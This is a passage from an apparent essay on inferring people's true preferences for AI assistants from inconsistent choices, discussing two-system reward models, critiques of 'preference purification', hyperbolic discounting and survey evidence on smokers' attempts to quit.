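*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* instead treats the conflict as one between two parts of a person that exist at the same time. It argues that this avoids having to choose between the person's earlier and later selves. If the utility of system 2, the slower and more deliberate system, is the person's true utility, then an intervention helps if it increases that utility.

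In the paper's example, someone on a diet chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1's rewards are 1 for the doughnut and 0 for the smoothie, while system 2's are −1 and 1. System 2 can overrule system 1, but the effort reduces system 2's reward by $\psi$ times the reward that system 1 loses. If $\psi$ is 3 and both snacks are available now, the smoothie is worth $1 - 3 = -2$ to system 2, so the person eats the doughnut, which is worth −1. With the paper's discount rates of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the same person would pick the smoothie when choosing today what to eat tomorrow.

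In this model, an assistant that talks the person into resisting the doughnut makes them worse off, because resisting is worth −2 and giving in is worth −1. If the assistant removes the doughnut instead, there is nothing to resist and the smoothie is worth its full 1. For the smoker, an observer would report two reward functions and the utility lost to self-control, and an assistant would remove the cigarettes instead of lecturing.

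The weak point is the assumption that only system 2's utility counts. The pleasure of smoking is part of the smoker's life too, and nothing in the model justifies leaving it out.

### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Infante and colleagues doubt that removing someone's errors reveals what they really want. They call the attempt "preference purification" and say it assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They question whether this agent would have complete and consistent preferences.

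One method they criticise was proposed by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker for a doctor treating an unconscious patient. The doctor fits prospect theory to the patient's earlier answers about risky treatments, removes the loss aversion and probability weighting, and chooses a treatment using the preferences that remain, much as a bias-correcting IRL system would. Infante and colleagues question whether the patient made an error at all. Someone who has just heard that a risk is 1 per cent will say it is 1 per cent if asked. Prospect theory describes the person's choices well, but it doesn't show that a miscalculation produced them.

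They also imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then suppose he has unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but this may not settle how he should weigh enjoyment against health. If it doesn't, he can keep choosing whatever is in front without making a reasoning error, and he would have no hidden ranking of cake and fruit for an observer to discover.

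Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest procedure, which they call regularisation. A researcher mapping unemployment may have to assign a single home to someone who has two, without claiming that it is the real one. Similarly, an observer could report a value of −6 for smoking because an assistant needs one consistent number to plan with, and state that the number depends on a convention.

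This criticism seems stronger against corrections for loss aversion than against helping the smoker. A cake's position gives Joe no reason to prefer it, whereas the smoker has a reason to quit and says so. Infante and colleagues themselves think two-system models may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. But their argument makes it hard to claim that −6 is the smoker's true valuation, because a person can sincerely want to quit without having an exact trade-off between pleasure and harm.

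### A patient smoker with poor foresight

All these accounts assume that the smoker knows what the cigarette will do. But the same reversals can come from a patient agent with poor foresight, like Gabaix and Laibson's driver. If such a smoker's estimates shrink with delay as the hyperbolic smoker's weights do, with $\alpha = 1$, then on average this smoker also values smoking at +0.67 in the moment and −0.5 the day before.

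This smoker's preferences don't conflict. The smoker cares about pleasure and harm equally at every date, and would refuse the cigarette if the harm were clear. An accurate and timely warning is therefore the best help, but it would do nothing for a smoker who discounts hyperbolically and already knows the harm.

Like the driver, the patient smoker wouldn't pay for commitment. Waiting for better information is sensible across all the choices they face, but it leads to the wrong choice about this cigarette. When it's time to smoke, the pleasure is clear, while the harm is still two days away and hard to judge. The day before, both are hard to judge, and the smoker happens to choose correctly with less information.

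An observer could try to tell the two smokers apart by describing the harm vividly to each and seeing whether they stop smoking. Experience should help too, since Gabaix and Laibson predict that people who know a type of choice well will act less impatiently. Someone who has suffered the harm two days after each of a thousand cigarettes should have learned to expect it. Real smokers get less of this feedback, because the worst harm comes decades later and may come only once.

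### What smokers say and do about quitting

Smokers' statements about smoking and their attempts to quit are also evidence of what they prefer. Gruber and Köszegi collected American figures, mostly from the early 1990s, when the country had 46 million smokers. Eight in ten said they wanted to quit, and 38 million had tried. The average smoker tried once every eight and a half months, and 54 per cent of serious attempts failed within a week.

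A smoker's stated wish to quit is good evidence against the simple conclusion that smokers like smoking, all things considered. It is weak evidence for any particular alternative, because it doesn't show how much the smoker would give up to quit. Becker and Murphy's rational addict would also want to quit if quitting were easier.

Attempts to quit are stronger evidence because they take effort. Becker and Murphy interpret failed attempts as experiments by people who don't yet know which method suits them. This is plausible for the first few, but at the average rate, someone who smokes for twenty years tries to quit 28 times. Gruber and Köszegi find it implausible that smokers learn so slowly.

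Smokers' forecasts are much less reliable as predictions. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. In the group smoking more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who expected to continue. This gap between forecast and behaviour is what we would expect from naive agents. An observer should give such a forecast almost no weight in predicting behaviour, though it may still show what the smoker hopes for.

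Regret has its own bias, because people often feel it when the harm has arrived and the pleasure is over. Gabaix and Laibson quote the economist Arthur Pigou, who thought that people undervalue past pleasures as they do future ones. If the smoker discounts the past with the same hyperbola, the cigarette seems worth $4/3 - 10 = -8.7$ two days later, compared with −6 undiscounted. A cigarette with a harm of only 3 would seem worth −1.7, so the smoker would regret it even though its undiscounted value is +1. Regret is therefore evidence that a choice did some harm, but it tends to exaggerate how bad the choice was.

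Researchers can also ask people how happy they are. Gruber and Mullainathan used Canadian surveys and found that higher local cigarette taxes increased happiness, a result O'Donoghue and Rabin cite in *Optimal Taxes for Sin Goods*. This is hard to explain if smokers are rational addicts, who should dislike paying more for something they have good reason to buy. But people's answers depend partly on what they are thinking about when asked, and Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly faces serious conceptual difficulties. Such surveys are more useful for comparing policies across many people than for learning what one smoker wants.

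Paying for commitment is the most specific evidence of a self-control problem. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make abstaining less unpleasant, from self-control devices, which make smoking less attractive. A person with consistent preferences might buy nicotine gum but generally wouldn't pay for a self-control device. But smokers bet with friends that they will quit, and smokers in one study tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit.

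Even smokers who know their weakness may not pay for such devices, because the devices may not work. Gruber and Köszegi imagine a firm selling an injection that makes smoking painful, and a competitor selling a drug that cancels the effect. The invented smoker might buy both. A sophisticated smoker would pay up to about 0.47 in the evening to lock away the next day's cigarettes, then up to about 0.67 the next day for a key. An observer that relied on the larger payment would give the smoker the key.
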